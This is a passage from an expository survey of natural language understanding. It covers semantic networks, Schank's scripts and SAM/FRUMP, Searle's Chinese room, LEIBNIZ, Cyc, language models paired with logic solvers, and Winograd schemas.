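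Masterman had earlier tried to choose translations with a thesaurus. Each word appears under several headings, and the method keeps the headings that words in the same sentence share. A line of Virgil about a farmer who parts the earth with a curved plough came out as "ploughman crooked ground plough plough", which conveys the right subject but without the grammar.

Yorick Wilks, who had worked with Masterman, combined concepts with sentence structure in an English–French program in the early 1970s. In his preference semantics, each word sense comes with a description of the kinds of concepts it prefers to combine with. "Interrogate" prefers a human doer and a human object. In "The policeman interrogated the crook", the "criminal" sense of "crook" satisfies both preferences and the "shepherd's staff" sense only one, so the program chooses the "criminal" sense. The program can still accept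 a reading that violates a preference if no other reading fits better. It accepts "My car drinks petrol" in this way, although "drink" prefers an animal as its doer.

Preferences can also mislead. In "The hunter licked his gun all over, and the stock tasted especially good", the verb "taste" favours the soup sense of "stock", but a reader knows that a gun has a stock and that the hunter has just licked the whole gun. To choose the right sense, the program would have to give this knowledge more weight than the preference of the nearest verb.

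### WordNet and BabelNet

WordNet, which George Miller and colleagues began at Princeton in 1985, applied the idea of a network to most general English vocabulary. Each of its roughly 117,000 nodes is a set of synonyms, so an ambiguous word belongs to several nodes. Superset links lead from "canary" through "finch" and "bird" to "animal", and a program can use them to answer "Is a canary an animal?" But WordNet has no general system of links for what things do or look like, so it is little help with "Can a canary sing?" It also separates words that belong to the same situation. "Racket", "ball" and "net" are in different parts of the hierarchy, with no link to show that people use all three to play tennis.

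BabelNet, introduced by Roberto Navigli and Simone Paolo Ponzetto in 2010, joins WordNet to Wikipedia and now covers hundreds of languages. A program matches WordNet's concepts with Wikipedia articles, and the links between Wikipedia's language editions supply many of the foreign words. The playpen and the writing pen have separate nodes, so a translation program can look up *parc* or *stylo* once it has chosen the right node, but making that choice is still the hard part. The automatic matching is sometimes wrong, and its errors affect every language attached to the node.

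### Knowledge graphs and language models

A knowledge graph is a semantic network that mostly holds facts about particular people, places and things. Google made the term popular in 2012. Each fact has three parts, such as "*Jaws* – director – Steven Spielberg". To find the country where the director of *Jaws* was born, a program follows links from the film to Spielberg, then to Cincinnati, then to the United States. A language model may well answer this correctly without the graph, but for an obscure film it might have learned only one of the facts, or might produce an unsupported answer.

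There are two main ways to combine a graph with a language model. The model can write a query for an existing graph, much as it writes SQL, or a program can build a new graph from a collection of documents and use it to choose which passages the model should read. HippoRAG 2, a system that Bernal Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues tested in 2025, takes the second approach. A language model extracts three-part facts from the documents. The system then starts from the facts and passages that best match the question and spreads a score along the links, in a modern version of spreading activation. It gives the highest-scoring passages to the model that answers the question.

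The gains depended heavily on the test. On multi-step questions from 2WikiMultihopQA, HippoRAG 2 scored about 71 out of 100 for how closely the words in its answers matched the official ones, compared with about 62 for a strong search program that had no graph. On MuSiQue, a harder set, the graph raised the score from about 46 to 49, and on HotpotQA it made almost no difference. The gain was largest on 2WikiMultihopQA, whose questions were written using links from Wikidata, a public knowledge graph, so that test suits a graph particularly well. Some other graph-based systems did worse than the search program on all three tests. Llama 3.3, a 2024 model, answered the questions, so the results don't show how much a graph would help the best models of 2026.

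## Filling in what a story leaves out: Schank's MARGIE and SAM

Quillian's network linked the definitions of words, but a story also depends on events its writer never mentions. If a customer orders a lobster and later leaves a large tip, readers assume the customer ate the lobster. In the 1970s Roger Schank and his students, first at Stanford and then at Yale, wrote programs meant to draw such conclusions.

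### One form for sentences with the same meaning

Schank introduced a notation called conceptual dependency in 1969. Two sentences with the same meaning were supposed to have the same representation, whatever their words or grammar. The notation replaces verbs with a small set of primitive acts, eleven in its best-known version. These are some of them:

| Act | What happens | Verbs that use it |
|---|---|---|
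| ATRANS | Possession, or another abstract relation, passes from one party to another | give, take, inherit |
| PTRANS | Something moves from one place to another | go, walk, fly |
| MTRANS | Information passes between people, or within one mind | tell, read, remember |
| MBUILD | Someone forms a new thought | decide, conclude |
| INGEST | Someone takes something into the body | eat, drink, breathe |
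| PROPEL | Someone or something applies a force | push, throw, hit |

"John gave Mary a book" becomes:

```
((ACTOR (JOHN) <=> (*ATRANS*) OBJECT (BOOK) FROM (JOHN) TO (MARY)))
```

The double arrow joins the actor to the act. "Mary got a book from John" becomes the same line, although John is the subject of the first sentence and Mary of the second. This assumes that John transferred the book, because "got" doesn't specify who did. If Mary took the book, she is the actor and the rest of the line stays the same.

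More complicated verbs combine several pieces. "John sold Mary a book" needs two ATRANS acts, one for the book and one for the money, each causing the other. To kill someone is to do something, perhaps unspecified, that causes the person's death.

The notation makes inference easier because a programmer can write one rule for many verbs. For example, the rule that the recipient of an ATRANS has the object afterwards works for "give", "get", "sell" and "inherit". But the notation loses some of what the writer chose to say. The line above doesn't show whether the original sentence was about John or about Mary.

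### MARGIE and the aspirin

*MARGIE* (Schank, Goldman and colleagues, 1973) described a program that used this notation to paraphrase sentences and draw inferences from them. One part translated English into conceptual dependency, a second drew the inferences, and a third turned the results back into English. Given "John killed Mary by choking her", the program produced "John strangled Mary" and a longer version in which Mary died because she couldn't breathe.

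From "John gave Mary an aspirin", MARGIE inferred that:

- John believes that Mary wants an aspirin.
- Mary is sick.
- Mary wants to feel better.
- Mary will swallow the aspirin.

These are sensible guesses, but any of them could be wrong. Mary might be collecting the aspirin for her father.

Charles Rieger, who wrote the inference part, distinguished sixteen kinds of inference, including causes, results, motives and likely next actions. Each conclusion was a new statement in the same notation, so the program could draw further inferences from it. If every statement led to just five others, a single sentence would produce 3,905 inferences in five rounds (5 + 25 + 125 + 625 + 3,125). Rieger hoped that inferences from different sentences would meet and show how the sentences were connected, much as Quillian's searches met at a shared concept. But a program that produces thousands of inferences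 also finds many connections that have nothing to do with the story. A fixed limit on the number of inferences would stop the program without helping it find the ones the writer had relied on.

### Scripts

The remedy was to store the likely inferences in advance. In *Scripts, Plans and Knowledge*, Schank and Abelson (1975) proposed that people understand everyday situations using scripts. A script is a stored sequence of the events that usually happen in a situation such as eating at a restaurant, with roles for the people and things involved. For unfamiliar situations, they proposed a separate kind of knowledge, about people's plans.

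Psychologists found some support for this as an account of human memory. Bower, Black and Turner (1979) pointed out that readers of a short restaurant story can say whether John ate and whether he received a bill, even if the text mentions neither. In their experiments, people who had read such stories tended to "remember" typical actions the stories had left out.

The Yale group's program SAM (Script Applier Mechanism) had three main scripts, for buses, subways and restaurants. The restaurant script was about 64,000 characters long. It consisted of scenes such as ordering and paying, with alternative paths through each scene. A default path supplied what normally happens when a story skips a scene. Other paths covered problems and their solutions, such as waiting for a free table, or walking out because no waiter comes.

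### SAM reads about a lobster

One of SAM's test stories has seven short sentences. The program translated each one into conceptual dependency, then searched its scripts for a matching event.

| Sentences in the story | What SAM matched | What the script added |
|---|---|---|
| John went to a restaurant. | A person moves (PTRANS) to the inside of a restaurant, which selects the restaurant script | John's goal is to eat |
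| The hostess seated John. The hostess gave John a menu. | Seating and receiving a menu | The menu lets John choose and order a meal |
| John ordered a lobster. | Ordering, with the lobster in the role of the meal | The cook prepares the lobster |
| He was served quickly. | Serving | The waiter brings the lobster to John |
| He left a large tip. He left the restaurant. | Tipping and leaving | John has eaten the lobster and paid the bill |

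The pattern in the first row fits both "walked into Leone's" and "came into Leone's from the subway", because it doesn't specify how John travelled or where he came from.

SAM summarized the story as "John went to a restaurant and he ate a lobster", although no sentence says that he ate. It could answer "Did he eat?" by using the eating event that the script supplied. When asked whether John paid the bill, SAM answered that he had. When asked why the hostess gave him a menu, it answered, so he could ask the waiter for a meal.

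The default events do not always apply. Course slides from the University of Pittsburgh show SAM's answers about a story in which a hamburger arrives burnt and John leaves. SAM answered that John did not eat the hamburger because it was overdone, and did not pay because he was angry and left. The story mentions neither anger nor payment. SAM's inferences are reasonable, but some customers would pay for a burnt hamburger to avoid a scene. SAM gave a less certain answer, "Probably", when asked whether John had sat down.

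Scripts also helped SAM interpret ambiguous sentences. From "When the check came," SAM could infer that a waiter brought the check to the customer, because the script included that event. In another story, a thief picks John's pocket on the subway, and John then can't pay for his lasagna. SAM connected the two events by checking whether anything earlier in the story explained the missing money. It represented the nine-sentence story with 56 main events and 39 supporting inferences. The scripts determined which inferences to include, so the process came to an end, after about eight minutes.

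This worked only if the programmers had foreseen roughly what would happen. The restaurant script had no version for fast food, and every script assumed a single main character. SAM stored events in a single sequence, so it couldn't properly represent events that happened at the same time, even a cook making lasagna while a wine steward poured the wine.

### From one representation to several languages

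SAM produced long paraphrases of the lobster story in English and Chinese. A separate generator for each language worked from the same representation of the story, which served as an interlingua, so SAM did not translate the English sentences one at a time. The group's later program FRUMP produced summaries in English, French, Spanish, Russian and Chinese in the same way.

This method is well suited to retelling a story. SAM could describe John's visit in Chinese without keeping English word order or finding an equivalent for each word. But a retelling can include events that the author left out, and a translation normally shouldn't. A faithful translator would have to distinguish events in the text from those added from the script. If the representation is wrong, the summary will be wrong in all five languages.

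### FRUMP reads the news

SAM's programmers wrote its test stories to fit its scripts. FRUMP, described in DeJong's *Skimming Stories in Real Time* (1979), provides better evidence because it read stories its programmers had never seen, directly from the United Press International (UPI) news wire. It had 48 "sketchy scripts", which contained only the most important facts about each kind of event. For an earthquake, these were the place, magnitude, damage and casualties. Once FRUMP had chosen a script, it searched the text for those facts and ignored most of the rest, so it usually needed less than ten seconds of computing time per story.

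FRUMP's summaries could be good. From a report of an earthquake in Greece, it extracted the location, the magnitude of 6.3 and the number of people injured, three. The report's first sentence gave neither number, so copying it would have made a worse summary. In a story about a plane crash in Colorado, FRUMP inferred that the plane had hit the ground and gave this a certainty of 6, compared with 10 for facts found in the text.

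On 5 April 1979 DeJong ran FRUMP for 24 hours. The wire carried 368 items, of which 121 were news stories that a script could in principle handle. FRUMP had the right script for 29 of these and processed 11 correctly, which is 38% of the 29 but only 3% of all items. DeJong writes that about 10% was more usual, and that this day had unusually few suitable stories. The most common cause of failure was missing vocabulary, which affected 11 stories.

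Failures on other days show what happened when FRUMP selected the wrong script:

| What UPI reported | FRUMP's summary | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev said that his country had once tested a neutron bomb | "Russian bombers have attacked Russia" | FRUMP had no script for weapons tests and read "bomb" as a verb |
| A bomb exploded in Jerusalem as Egypt and Israel signed a peace treaty | "Egypt and Israel have agreed to a treaty" | It had a script for treaties but none for this kind of bombing |
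| Arab states pledged money to help Uganda's president, Idi Amin, fight an invasion from Tanzania | "Idi Amin has sent troops into Tanzania", with soldiers injured | "Pledged" was not in the dictionary |
| Pantyhose had killed the business of the girdle designer Paula Blatt | "Paula Blatt has been killed" | FRUMP skipped the words it could not interpret between "killed" and her name |

DeJong corrected the first three by adding scripts or words and running the stories again. The corrected summaries show that FRUMP could use the additions, but not how often it would already have the scripts and words a new story required. That frequency mattered for one of FRUMP's intended uses, predicting international crises by counting friendly and hostile acts between countries.

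The mistake with the Blatt story has no such simple remedy. DeJong thought that a script could not anticipate the story of a woman trying to revive her girdle business. Parsing the sentence would have prevented the mistake, because the object of "killed" is "her business", not "Paula Blatt". But DeJong had designed FRUMP to search for the facts its scripts predicted instead of parsing each sentence first, and he did not want to return to the older approach. He hoped that a program with knowledge of people's plans could one day reject such readings. FRUMP had knowledge about deaths that a level-one program lacks, but misapplied it because it lacked level-one information.

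### Why level two?

Ostapov places Schank's programs on level two, which has bare nodes and relies heavily on inference rules. This is a fair description of much of SAM. SAM represented a lobster as just a kind of food, and a waiter as a human with a role in the restaurant script. It had no description of lobsters that could explain why a customer might need a bib.

But the difference between levels two and three is small here. Scripts are a store of general knowledge, which is a feature of level three. FRUMP also represented a death as −10 on a scale of health and an injury as −3. Ostapov borrowed both such scales and the list of acts from this earlier work. Level three mainly adds fuller descriptions of people and things, and a knowledge base that does not depend on a script for each situation.

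### Searle's Chinese room

Some people took programs like SAM as evidence that computers could literally understand stories. Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, argued against this view, using Schank's work as his main example. If a story says that a man ordered a hamburger, found it burnt and stormed out without paying, people can tell that he did not eat it, and a program with a restaurant script can give the same answer. Searle denied that the program therefore understands the story or explains how people understand it.

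The man in Searle's Chinese room starts with a large batch of Chinese writing, which he can't tell apart from Japanese. People outside pass in a second batch, with rules in English for matching its symbols with those in the first. They then pass in a third batch, with more rules for choosing which symbols to pass back. The first batch is a script, the second is a story about a hamburger and the third consists of questions about the story. The man doesn't know any of this, however good his answers are.

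Because the man does everything a computer does when it runs the program, Searle concludes that running a program can't be enough for understanding. Searle says the same argument applies to SAM, ELIZA and any other program that simulates human thought. It would then apply to a language model too, however well the model answers.

Searle's target is "strong AI", the claim that a computer with the right program literally has a mind. He does not object to "weak AI", which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* describes as the more limited claim that computers simulate thought and that the simulations can be useful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* connects the argument to a wider dispute about functionalism. Functionalists hold that a mental state is defined by its causes and effects, so silicon could in principle support a mind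 as well as neurons can. Searle holds that anything with a mind must have causal powers equal to those of a brain, and that a program alone cannot provide them.

In what is called the systems reply, many critics say that the man is only one part of a larger system, which also includes the rules and the batches of symbols. The whole system might understand Chinese even if the man does not, just as a person can understand English although no single neuron does.

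Searle answers by letting the man memorize everything. He can leave the room and do all the work in his head, so the whole system is in him, but he still doesn't understand Chinese.

This answer does not settle the matter. If someone asks the man in English whether the customer ate the hamburger, he has no idea, but if the same question comes in Chinese, he produces the right answer. Defenders of the systems reply can say that his brain now supports two sets of mental states, and that the English-speaking set has no access to the other. Searle finds it absurd to credit the memorized rules with understanding. The two sides disagree about whether a person who carries out a process must share any understanding it produces, and the thought experiment assumes that the person must.

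The systems reply is only that a system of rules could understand, so someone can accept it without believing that SAM understood the lobster story. SAM's rules covered a few situations in one narrow way, and its representation of a lobster contained almost nothing about lobsters.

**The robot reply.** Other critics accept that a program like Schank's doesn't understand, but say it would if it controlled a robot. With a camera and arms, the robot could see a hamburger, pick it up and connect the word with the object.

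Searle first points out that this concedes part of his argument, since it makes understanding depend on something besides manipulating symbols. He then imagines the man inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols now come from the camera, and some of the symbols the man sends out move the robot's arms. The man doesn't know this and follows his rules as before. Searle concludes that the robot still doesn't understand what it sees or does. Someone who accepts the systems reply can object again that the man is only a part of the robot.

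Ostapov's defence of level four is a version of the robot reply. He adds that a robot does not work only by strict algorithms, because not all of its actions can be described formally. This is true of the motors and the camera lens, but Searle's objection concerns the program between them, which still receives numbers from the camera and sends numbers to the motors.

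## Answering from stored facts and rules: LEIBNIZ and Cyc

Schank's group wrote much of the information their programs needed about individual words directly into the code. Ostapov (2011) argued in *Object-oriented semantics of English in natural language understanding system* that this would make it hard to move to dictionaries of a realistic size. Ostapov's program, LEIBNIZ, keeps the data separate from the code. It has dictionaries of about 2,400 words, a database of facts from its input text, and a knowledge base of general facts. It was an experiment for an ordinary Windows PC, but the papers about it are detailed enough for a reader to trace each step from a question to its answer.

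### Records with fixed slots

The forms that LEIBNIZ fills in are records called typed predicates. The type determines which slots a record has:

| Type | Some of its slots |
|---|---|
| Person | Sex, first name, last name, date of birth, profession |
| Thing | Name, class, weight, colour, length, owner |
| Action | Type of action, verb, doer, object, place, time, tool, purpose |
| Event (a change of state) | Who or what changes, scale, state before, state after, place, time |

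Every record also has a code, and other records use the code to refer to it. Without the empty slots, "Petrov has a pistol" might look like this:

```
person(p1, last_name: petrov)
thing(t1, name: pistol)
action(a1, type: HAVE, doer: p1, object: t1)
```

This avoids some of the confusion Woods found in earlier networks, because the slot for a thing's weight can't be mistaken for the slot for the person who did something.

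### What a verb accepts

The verb dictionary states which kinds of noun can go with each verb. In the entry for "shoot" in the sense of killing, the subject and direct object must each be a person, and a noun after "with" must be a weapon. Linguists call such conditions selectional restrictions.

LEIBNIZ uses these restrictions to choose between meanings. In Ostapov's example "A man works with magnetic field", "field" could mean a place. But the dictionary allows "work with" to take an abstract object, so the program drops the meaning in which the field is where the man works. LEIBNIZ also uses the restrictions to detect nonsense. It rejects "A man plays physic" (meaning physics) because "play" cannot take a science as its object.

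Wilks's program treated similar conditions only as preferences, so it could accept "My car drinks petrol". LEIBNIZ would have to reject that sentence unless someone added another sense of "drink". Its 27 noun classes, which include person, weapon, food and thing, are also broad. A toy box and an inkstand are both things, so the classes don't help decide which of them fits inside which kind of pen.

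The definitions in the knowledge base rest on a set of primitives, S₀, words whose meanings are built into the program. Definitions of words in a second set, S₁, use only words from S₀. Definitions in S₂ can use words from S₀ and S₁, and so on, so no definition leads back to itself. The program seldom has to trace a definition all the way back to primitives. To check whether someone with a pistol has a weapon, it needs only the entry that describes a pistol as a weapon held in the hand.

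### Matching a simple question

One of Ostapov's test stories is about a ship's captain who hears a strange voice at night, sails north-west and finds a man asleep in a small boat. To answer "What did the men reach?", LEIBNIZ goes through these steps:

1. It parses the question and builds an action record in which the direct object is missing.
2. It selects the stored actions with the same type of action and the same tense, and checks that both are positive or both negative.
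3. It compares the verbs, allowing synonyms, and then the doers, places, times, purposes and tools.
4. It takes the direct object from the record that matches and prints "boat".

If no record matches, the program tries inference. For a yes-or-no question about an action such as reaching or ordering, it compares the direct objects too, and prints "Yes" if everything matches. For a question about an event, it prints "No" if it finds no match, so it can't distinguish an event that didn't happen from one the story doesn't mention.

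The program compares people crudely. If the question gives only a last name, it compares only last names, so in a story with two Browns it could return facts about the wrong one. The story also seems to have been reworded to suit the parser, with sentences such as "the man messaged that he executed a record voyage".

### Who shot the girl?

For logical questions LEIBNIZ needs rules. Ostapov writes them as Horn clauses, which have the form

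P ← Q₁, Q₂, ..., Qₙ

and mean that P is true if all the conditions Q₁ to Qₙ are true. A clause with no conditions is simply a fact. Ostapov describes the rule for solving a murder in words, but in simplified form it amounts to this clause:

```
shot(X, girl) ← at_the_scene(X), has_motive(X), has_weapon(X)
```

LEIBNIZ is written in Prolog, a programming language based on such clauses. To answer "Who shot the girl?", a Prolog program looks for a clause whose conclusion matches the question, then tries to prove each condition in turn, looking for a value of X that makes all three true. Resolution is replacing a goal with the conditions that would prove it, and unification is finding values that make two expressions match.

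In *Inference and Plausible Reasoning in a Natural Language Understanding System*, Ostapov (2012) gives the program a short story about a murder. A man shot a girl at 8 p.m. on 7 November at 9 Street1 Street. Petrov met a friend at that address, and bought cheese after 7 p.m. Petrov is a criminal and has a pistol.

| Check | Fact about Petrov | General knowledge the program uses |
|---|---|---|
| Place | He met a friend at the address | None needed here |
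| Motive | He is a criminal | A criminal may shoot a person to get money |
| Weapon | He has a pistol | A pistol is a weapon, and people shoot with weapons |

If the database had not placed Petrov at the address, the program could have used a stored street map and average speeds to work out whether he had time to get there. But the database does place him there, and he passes all three checks. LEIBNIZ answers "Who shot a girl in 9 Street1 Street?" with "Petrov". When asked why, it answers "as subject is criminal", and when asked how, "by pistol".

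But these facts only make Petrov a suspect. The story doesn't say when he met his friend or where he bought the cheese, and nobody saw him fire. We can reasonably assume that whoever shot the girl was there and had a weapon and a motive. The rule reverses this, so that anyone who meets those conditions is taken to have shot her. A second armed criminal in the building would meet them too, and the program can't account for a killer who isn't in its database. Even recording this doubt is awkward with Horn clauses, because each has a single conclusion and so can't express that either Petrov or someone else fired the shot.

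Ostapov accepts that such answers have only "a certain degree of validity", but the program prints the name without any warning, whereas SAM could answer "Probably". From the same database, LEIBNIZ answers "Petrov" when asked who plans to rob the office at that address, although none of the sentences mentions a plan. This matters because Ostapov proposes using the method in criminal investigations.

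The verb dictionary can also add facts that the story doesn't support. LEIBNIZ answers "Why is a girl dead?" with "man shot girl", but the story never says that she died. LEIBNIZ gets her death from the dictionary entry for "shoot", which lowers the victim's health to −100, so it would also treat a girl who was only wounded as dead.

Ostapov's papers report worked examples like these but no test scores. DeJong ran FRUMP on a day's news and counted its failures. Without a similar trial, we can't tell how often LEIBNIZ would answer correctly about a text that nobody had prepared for it.

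### Cyc: writing down common knowledge by hand

The murder example needed only a few general facts. Douglas Lenat wanted to give a computer millions, and in 1984 he began the Cyc project to write them down by hand. Cyc is the most serious attempt so far at the encyclopedia that Bar-Hillel thought impossible, although Lenat was mainly interested in the facts encyclopedias leave out. *CYC* (Lenat, 1995) gives examples such as "You have to be awake to eat" and the fact that half a lump of peanut butter is still peanut butter, while half a table is not a table.

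In 1986 Lenat estimated that building Cyc would take at least 250,000 rules and 1,000 person-years, and probably twice that. By 1995 the team had spent about 100 person-years and entered about a million statements, using some 100,000 basic concepts. Lenat and Marcus report in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (2023) that Cyc had by then taken 2,000 person-years and contained tens of millions of statements. The effort had reached Lenat's higher estimate, but Cyc still wasn't finished.

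To find out what was missing, the staff read random pieces of text and looked for things the writer had assumed readers knew. For example, readers understand "The horse was led into the barn while its head was still wet" because they know that horses have heads and barns don't. The staff then made each fact as general as they could, in this case "animals have heads". Generalizing saved a lot of work. For 10,000 kinds of living thing, there are about 100 million ordered pairs that Cyc might need to tell apart. A single rule covers them by assuming that nothing belongs to two kinds unless one is a subtype of the other.

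Cyc assigns each statement to one or more contexts, because a statement can be true in one context and false in another. For example, "You can see people's noses, but not their hearts" is false during heart surgery. About 10,000 of these contexts have names. Cyc can list several Jedi in the *Star Wars* context and answer in the real-world context that there are none, without contradicting itself.

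Most statements are also true only by default. Cyc collects arguments for and against each possible answer and generally gives priority to the more specific arguments. Suppose most Spaniards speak Spanish at home but most residents of the city of Vitoria speak Basque. (In reality, most residents speak Spanish.) If Fred is a Spaniard from Vitoria, Cyc infers that he probably speaks Basque. This resembles Touretzky's rule for penguins, and LEIBNIZ needed to compare arguments this way in the Petrov example.

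**A worked inference.** Lenat and Marcus ask whether a person who sees their daughter take her first step is smiling. One of the rules Cyc needs is that people love their children:

(∀x)(∀y) ((is-a(x, Person) ∧ parent(x, y)) ⇒ loves(x, y))

Here ∀ means "for every", ∧ means "and", and ⇒ means "implies". The argument goes as follows:

1. A daughter is a child, so the person loves her.
2. Someone who sees an event knows who did what, so the person knows that she has taken her first step.
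3. A first step is a significant accomplishment, and an accomplishment by someone you love makes you happy.
4. People smile when something makes them happy, so the person is smiling.

Cyc starts by assuming that the person is not smiling and derives a contradiction. Each rule has exceptions, so Lenat and Marcus call the result a strong argument rather than a proof. Cyc can print the whole chain of reasoning when a user asks why.

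Searching for such chains among millions of statements is very slow. Unlike the designers of description logics, Lenat kept an expressive language and gave up the guarantee that Cyc would find every conclusion that follows from its statements. To speed up the search, Cyc uses more than 1,100 specialized reasoning programs. One stores chains of locations in advance, so that Cyc can look up in one step whether Austin is in the Milky Way. A general theorem prover was meant to take over if the others failed, but it ran out of time on more than a million queries in a row, and the team switched it off around 2013.

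### What Cyc could answer

Cyc's best results combined facts that nobody had put together before. When asked for pictures of strong and adventurous people, it found a photograph of a man climbing a rock face, because it had a rule that climbing takes strength and a taste for adventure. In a project with the Cleveland Clinic, it looked for causes behind statistical links between genetic mutations and diseases. One chain of reasoning, about ten steps long, led from a mutation to early osteoporosis and predicted slightly raised vitamin D, which researchers could check in patients' records.

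Cyc also had striking gaps. Vaughan Pratt, a computer scientist at Stanford, visited the project in 1994 with a list of questions, most of which were far too hard for it. In Finney's (2001) retelling, *Re: IP: Birth of a Thinking Machine*, Cyc had a statement that bread is food but could not work out that bread is not a drink. It had the relative sizes of the planets but not their actual sizes, and it had nothing to connect hunger with starvation.

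Cyc did much better in a Pentagon test in 1998. Each team received 300 pages of material to enter into its system, followed by complicated questions. According to the company that develops Cyc, it scored higher than about a dozen other systems combined. Finney considers the two results compatible. The Pentagon tested how well Cyc reasoned from facts its staff had just entered, while Pratt tested whether it already contained everyday facts.

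Lenat expected a million hand-written statements to be enough for Cyc to start learning by reading. In 2016 MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* reported that Cyc's developers considered it ready for practical use. Liu's *Cyc* concludes that after 40 years and $200 million there is still "no evidence of its general intelligence", and that the company's secrecy made matters worse.

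Others judge Cyc more kindly. Stephen Wolfram, the creator of the software Mathematica, calls it a "magnificent experiment" in *Logic, Math and AI*, though he never managed to use it and thinks it showed that logic alone is not enough. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues in *Doug Lenat, 1950-2023* that machines still need a way to represent common sense and reason about it, which Lenat was trying to give them. Marcus had written the 2023 paper with Lenat, so he is not an independent judge. *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* (2025) also calls for a large shared store of such knowledge, noting that developers still build their own for each project.

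Liu's verdict on Lenat's largest claim seems right, since Cyc never read well enough to teach itself. Lenat and Marcus admit that its handling of English was often not good enough, which made much of its knowledge hard to reach without someone who could write CycL, its logical language.

### Language models as translators for a solver

A language model might do the translating. Lenat and Marcus report that GPT-3 wrote a CycL version of a question asking whether "you" had touched something blue in the French capital on a particular day in 2022. The translation looked convincing at first, but it represented the date as what touched the object, left out "you", and gave some predicates the wrong number of arguments.

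Researchers now often pair a language model with a solver, a program that finds values satisfying a set of logical conditions or proves that there are none. The model translates the text into logic and the solver does the reasoning. Sarkar (2026), in *From Errors to Proofs*, tested this on 77 puzzles, 14 of which had no solution. The puzzles involved tasks such as seating guests, colouring graphs and scheduling staff. Gemma 4 31B, a mid-sized open model, translated them into answer set programming, a relative of Prolog in which some rules forbid combinations of facts.

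| Method | Correct (%) | Unsolvable puzzles given a false solution (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The model answers at once | 74.0 | 21.4 |
| The model reasons in words first | 98.7 | 0 |
| The model translates and the solver answers | 84.4 | 0 |
| The same, with the solver's error messages sent back to the model | 88.3 | 0 |
| The same, with the conflicting conditions sent back | 89.6 | 0 |

Using the solver was no more accurate than reasoning in words. On the first attempt, the model failed all 12 scheduling problems, where it had to write rules that count workers across days and shifts. It solved four of them after corrections. On the other six kinds of puzzle, every translation led to a correct answer.

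The last method in the table deals with translations that contradict themselves. The program tries removing each of the model's conditions in turn, and leaves it out if the remaining conditions still contradict each other. This leaves a minimal set of conditions that can't all be true. For one roster, the seven conditions in this set were the number of workers required on the last day and a limit on shifts for each of the six workers. The model then corrected the requirement for the last day, which it had made too strict.

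A solver guarantees that its answer is correct only for the program it receives. When Sarkar gave a second, weaker model only the solver's error message, the model often kept changing its conditions until an unsolvable puzzle had a solution. It produced false solutions for 79% of the unsolvable puzzles, compared with 7% when it received the conflicting conditions.

Sarkar's puzzles also state every condition the solver needs, so they don't test the common knowledge that Cyc was meant to supply. In the murder story, a language model could add that a pistol is a weapon. But if it also added Ostapov's rule, the solver would correctly deduce that Petrov was guilty.

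Translating ordinary sentences into logic is also still a problem. *Improving Symbolic Translation of Language Models for Logical Reasoning* (2026) cites evidence that even the most advanced models make systematic errors when translating a single sentence. The paper has the model list its predicates before writing the formulas, so that a checker can catch predicates with the wrong number of arguments. LEIBNIZ avoids this mistake because its predicates have fixed slots, but it can't represent anything that doesn't fit those slots.

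Such a checker can't detect a well-formed formula that means the wrong thing. For the Chinese logic test *HyperLogic* (2026), two models translated each problem independently and human experts reviewed the results, but the paper warns that both models may have misread a problem in the same way. A correct answer doesn't prove that the translation is correct either. *Beyond Surface Forms* (2026) points out that an error can stay hidden if the solver doesn't need the mistranslated part to reach its conclusion. In the murder story, a model could record that Petrov sold the cheese instead of buying it, and the mistake would show up only when someone asked about the cheese.

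## Choosing what a pronoun refers to: Winograd schemas

Lenat's staff looked for missing facts by asking what a writer had taken for granted. Pronouns often depend on such facts. In "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence", readers take "they" to mean the councilmen. If "advocated" replaces "feared", readers take "they" to mean the demonstrators. Grammar can't decide between them, because it is the same in both sentences. LEIBNIZ's verb dictionary wouldn't help either, because both nouns refer to people, who can fear or advocate violence. Readers rely on what they know about why officials might refuse a permit, usually without noticing the choice.

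Terry Winograd first used the example to make a point about translation in *Procedures as a Representation for Data in a Computer Program*, his 1970 thesis about SHRDLU, a program that followed English commands. In this version, women wanted the permit. French uses *elles* for a group of women and *ils* for any other group of people, so "they" becomes *ils* if it means the councilmen and *elles* if it means the women. Davis (2016) notes in *Winograd Schemas and Machine Translation* that the example no longer illustrated this point after Winograd changed "women" to "demonstrators" in the 1972 book version of the thesis. The change made the intended reading clearer, but French would normally use *ils* for both groups.

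### An alternative to the Turing test

*The Winograd Schema Challenge* (Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern, 2012) proposed a test made up entirely of Winograd schemas, which are pairs of sentences that differ in only a word or two. Both sentences mention the same two people, things or groups and contain a pronoun that could grammatically refer to either. The difference in wording changes which one the pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big", "it" refers to the trophy. If "big" is replaced with "small", "it" refers to the suitcase.

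The program sees only one sentence from each pair, chosen at random. A program that always picks the noun nearest the pronoun will be right about one sentence in every pair and wrong about the other, so its expected score is 50%, the same as for guessing. The same is true of any clue that does not depend on the changed word.

The changed word can itself give the answer away, or fail to make it obvious. Levesque and colleagues rejected these pairs:

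| Rejected pair | Problem |
|---|---|
| The women stopped taking the pills because they were pregnant / carcinogenic | Only women can be pregnant and only pills can be carcinogenic, so a program can ignore the rest of the sentence |
| The racecar zoomed by the school bus because it was going so fast / slow | "Racecar" and "fast" often occur together; with a delivery truck instead of a racecar, the pair is acceptable |
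| Frank was jealous / pleased when Bill said that he was the winner | A jealous Frank means that Bill won, but a pleased Frank could be happy for either of them |

Winograd schemas were meant to be "Google-proof", meaning that word counts from a large collection of text would not reveal the answers. *A Collection of Winograd Schemas* includes some of the checks for this. In one schema, Joe's uncle can still beat him at tennis although "he" is 30 years older (or younger). Google reported 14.5 million pages for "uncle older" and 9.6 million for "uncle younger". But "older" was almost four times as common as "younger" overall, so "uncle" had no special connection with "older".

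Levesque and colleagues thought this test better than Turing's, in which a machine has to pretend to be a person and invent details such as its height and parents. Programs in such contests also avoided direct answers by making jokes, and two judges could read the same conversation and disagree. Each schema has two possible answers, only one of them right, so a program can't avoid the question and nobody needs an expert to mark it. Fifty questions would take a person about 25 minutes. In 2014, according to the website Commonsense Reasoning, a chatbot called Eugene Goostman fooled 30% of its judges in a Turing test, which increased interest in alternatives.

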